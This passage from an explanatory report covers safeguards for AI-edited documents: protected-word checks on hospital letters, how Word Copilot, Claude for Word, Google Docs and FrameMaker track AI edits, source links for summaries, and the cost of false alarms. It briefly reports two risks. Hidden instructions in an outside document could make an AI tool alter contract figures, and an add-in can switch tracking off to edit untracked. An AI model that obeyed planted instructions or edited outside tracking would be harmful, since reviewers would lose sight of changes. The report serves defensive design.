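| Take 50 mg once daily. | DOSE-A is missing | 50 mg is not in the signed letter | Stopped |
| Do restart DRUG-A. | All present | The instruction about ibuprofen has lost its "not" | Stopped |
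| Call the ward if you feel dizzy and faint. | All present | Matches | Goes to the doctor |

If the program stops a letter, the patient gets the signed wording or a member of staff fixes the new version.

None of the rules catches the last change. A patient who feels dizzy but not faint may now decide not to call. The hospital could add "and" and "or" to the protected words, but a plain-language tool splits and joins sentences so often that the program would stop a large share of harmless letters. An AI model with a checklist might detect the change, but Kaliutau's test edits altered certainty, frequency and precision, so they don't show how often a model would catch this one.

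The hospital shows the doctor both versions side by side, and the doctor makes the final decision to approve or reject the new one. If a formatting program later changes 5 mg to 50 mg, the approval lapses and the mailing software blocks the letter.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a complete system like this on real letters. The evidence for its parts comes mostly from code, configuration files and short test passages.

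### What word processors and legal editors show

Many offices have no such system and rely on their word processor's tracked changes, which show AI edits in some products but not in others.

**Microsoft Word.** Microsoft's roadmap entry *Copilot can edit your document by default in Word* (February 2026) describes a chat feature that edits the open document directly unless the user turns this off. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* explains that Word tracks these edits if Track Changes is on, but that Copilot can't turn it on.

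That help page may be out of date. In April, Hendrich (2026) announced in *Copilot in Word* that users can now turn on tracking from Copilot, and Microsoft (2026) scheduled the general release for June and early July. Both announcements describe changes as "visible by default", but neither says that Word always tracks them. One of Hendrich's sample requests begins by asking Copilot to turn tracking on, so doing that first is safest.

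Copilot's legal features are stricter. Microsoft's guide says they propose edits as tracked changes, which remain tracked after the user accepts them into the document. In a contract review, an "Accept All" button inserts every suggestion at once. Chauhan (2026), in *Word*, describes software that applies the edits by fixed rules, so the model doesn't have to generate every revision. This resembles Davineni's design, but Chauhan gives no error rates. Microsoft's *Copilot for Legal* warns that the features can miss relevant clauses and produce plausible text that is legally wrong.

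Claude for Word tracks its edits only when the user enters a tracked changes mode, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word*. Users can also select a passage so that Claude edits only that part. The add-in's activity doesn't appear in Anthropic's audit logs for enterprise customers, and the chat history stays in the user's browser. A law firm may therefore have little record of an untracked edit beyond the saved versions of the file. Anthropic also warns that hidden instructions in an outside document could make the tool alter contract terms or financial figures.

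In Google Docs, Gemini's edits appear as suggestions, which the user can accept one at a time or all at once, according to Google's *Write & edit with Gemini in Docs*. They stay private until the user approves them (9to5Google, 2026). Google also describes an older feature in which clicking "Replace" puts the new text in place of the old.

Tracking can miss some changes even when a user has turned it on. Copilot may delete a reviewer's comment when it edits the paragraph the comment belongs to. Word tracks formatting and moved text by default, but users can turn off either one, according to Microsoft's *Advanced Track Changes Options*. An add-in can also switch tracking off, edit the text and switch it back on. Microsoft's *Track changes in Word* describes a password lock that keeps other people from turning tracking off, and a "No Markup" view that hides the marks without removing them.

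Adobe FrameMaker, a program for manuals and other long documents, has larger gaps in its change tracking. Tracking is off by default, according to Adobe's *Turn text edit tracking on or off*. Even when it is on, it misses changes to formatting, equations and the content of cross-references. It also misses any text that another program adds or deletes through FrameMaker's programming interface (Adobe's *Tracked and untracked text edits*), so an AI tool connected that way could rewrite a paragraph without the change being tracked. Adobe's *Saving and publishing a document with track text edits* adds that exporting to a web page normally accepts all pending edits, so text that nobody approved can be published.

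An organization that needs to know everything that changed should run a separate diff against the signed version instead of relying on the editor's own marks.

### Links from a summary to its source

A reviewer can't use a diff to check a summary. If a tool reduces a three-page note to five lines, the diff shows nearly the whole note as deleted, which is expected of a summary. The reviewer has to check each statement in the summary against the sentence it came from.

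Software can help by linking each statement to its source. Claude for Word and Copilot's legal features already provide citations that take the reader to the relevant passage. For a medical summary, the link should also contain the signed note's hash, so it points to one exact version. A Google Docs revision ID wouldn't work because Google guarantees it for only 24 hours.

A link shows the reviewer where to look, but not whether the source supports the statement. Links also can't reveal omissions, so the software has to list every drug and warning in the note that no statement in the summary links to.

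The links should lead to the signed note, not to another derived record. In the tacrolimus example, a doctor could use direct links to see that all four later records came from one sentence. That sentence would still wrongly read "Continue tacrolimus", but once someone corrected it, the hospital could use the same links to find the records that needed fixing.

### False alarms and legitimate changes

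Strict checks also stop correct documents. In records from Solus, the writing platform that uses PatchWrite and employs or otherwise works with Yang, 45 of 157 checks failed because a number in a table was missing from the experiment log. The software can't distinguish invented numbers from real results that nobody logged, and these failures may have included both.

The number of false alarms determines whether a hospital has enough staff time for the checks. Suppose it sends 400 letters a day, two have a dangerous change, and the program stops both. Reviewing a stopped letter takes two minutes. If the program also stops 3% of the harmless letters, staff have 14 to review, which takes 28 minutes. If it stops 30%, they have about 121 to review, which takes four hours, and only about one in 60 of those has a dangerous change. These figures are invented, but they show why it is worth making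 a good list of equivalent phrases, so that the program stops fewer harmless letters.

The automatic checks take little time, and most of the delay comes from waiting for people. PatchWrite's conversion check took about 0.2 seconds on short papers, and a patch is usually quicker to generate than a complete rewrite.

People sometimes need to change protected content. If new tests show that the patient's kidneys are failing, the doctor may want to reduce the dose to 2.5 mg. Blocking every dose change would encourage staff to retype the letter in a program without any checks. The system should instead let the doctor request a change to that one field and give a reason, then require a signature on the new version. An AI tool can prepare the request but should not be able to approve it. Davineni's software likewise can submit a change for review but has no function to apply it.
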